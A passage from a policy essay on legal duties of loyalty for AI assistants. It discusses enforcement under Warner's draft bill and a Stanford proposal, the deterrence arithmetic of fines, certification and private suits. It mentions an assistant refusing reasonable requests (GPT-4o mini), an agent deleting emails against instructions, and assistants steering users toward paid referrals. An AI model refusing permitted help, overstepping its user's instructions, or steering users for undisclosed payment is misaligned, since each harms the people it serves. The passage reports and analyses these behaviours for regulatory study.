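Under the draft, Nadia could complain to the FTC but couldn't sue, because only the FTC could enforce it. The draft attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider, so her case would be much stronger if other users had similar experiences. Outside the draft, she might have a claim under state consumer law, or for breach of contract if the provider had promised loyalty in its terms. Under the Stanford proposal, she could sue only if Congress gave individuals that right. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill also doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

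Both sets of rules might fail to cover a simpler version of the case, in which the assistant only recommends the flat and Nadia applies herself. The assistant might then never deal with a large platform on her behalf, in which case Warner's draft would not apply. The Stanford duty requires delegated authority, and a first law limited to healthcare and finance would leave out housing. Companies could avoid some duties by having assistants advise people instead of acting for them. That would be a serious gap, since participants in Herweg's experiment chose a worse fund on a chatbot's advice alone.

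### Whether anyone could enforce the duty

A user who never sees the cheaper flat has no reason to complain. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that breaches will usually be invisible and individual losses small, so they don't rely on private lawsuits. They would require companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, and agents to carry verifiable credentials showing who deployed them and what they are allowed to do. Incident reports should help with accidents, such as an agent deleting emails against instructions, but less with paid steering, because a company that arranged a referral deal is unlikely to regard the resulting recommendation as an incident.

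Audits could find what users miss, and they would also make fines more effective. Suppose a provider earns €200 each time it steers a user, the chance that a regulator proves it is q, and the fine per user is F. Steering stops being profitable on average when:

q × F > 200

If q is 5%, the fine must exceed €4,000 per user, but if audits and better records raise q to 50%, anything over €400 is enough. Warner's rule that each affected user counts as a separate violation matters because a single fine of €4,000 would not deter a company that had collected thousands of fees.

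Certification could spare the FTC from inspecting every provider, but it could also protect a disloyal one. Under Warner's draft, a certified provider would be presumed to comply unless the FTC rebutted the presumption. The draft excludes certifiers that earn most of their revenue from a single provider. A certifier could still depend on fees from several providers, any of which might leave if the certifier became too strict.

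Few people would sue over an extra $25, so small losses are a problem mainly for private lawsuits. Some state chatbot legislation suggests a remedy. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Washington's law lets individuals sue and that an Oregon bill adds statutory damages, which people can claim without proving the size of their loss. Most of the state measures in Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) rely on attorneys general, but a significant minority allow private suits. Private suits would make enforcement less dependent on the FTC's priorities, but they could also make companies so cautious that their assistants refuse reasonable requests, as GPT-4o mini did. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting private suits to undisclosed payments, which a company can avoid without refusing anyone help.

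The duty could also be costly for people who use free assistants. Davis Wright Tremaine expect Warner's bill to strain businesses that depend on advertising and profiling and push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. If a subscription cost €120 a year and steering cost the average user of a free assistant €50, most people would save money by accepting the steering. If steering cost them €200, they would be better off subscribing. Nobody has measured how much steering actually costs users, and an average would hide losses as large as Nadia's.

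A provider could keep a free version by charging sponsors a flat fee that doesn't depend on what users choose. The provider would then earn nothing extra for each tenant it sends to the agency, though the agency might not renew the deal if no tenants came.
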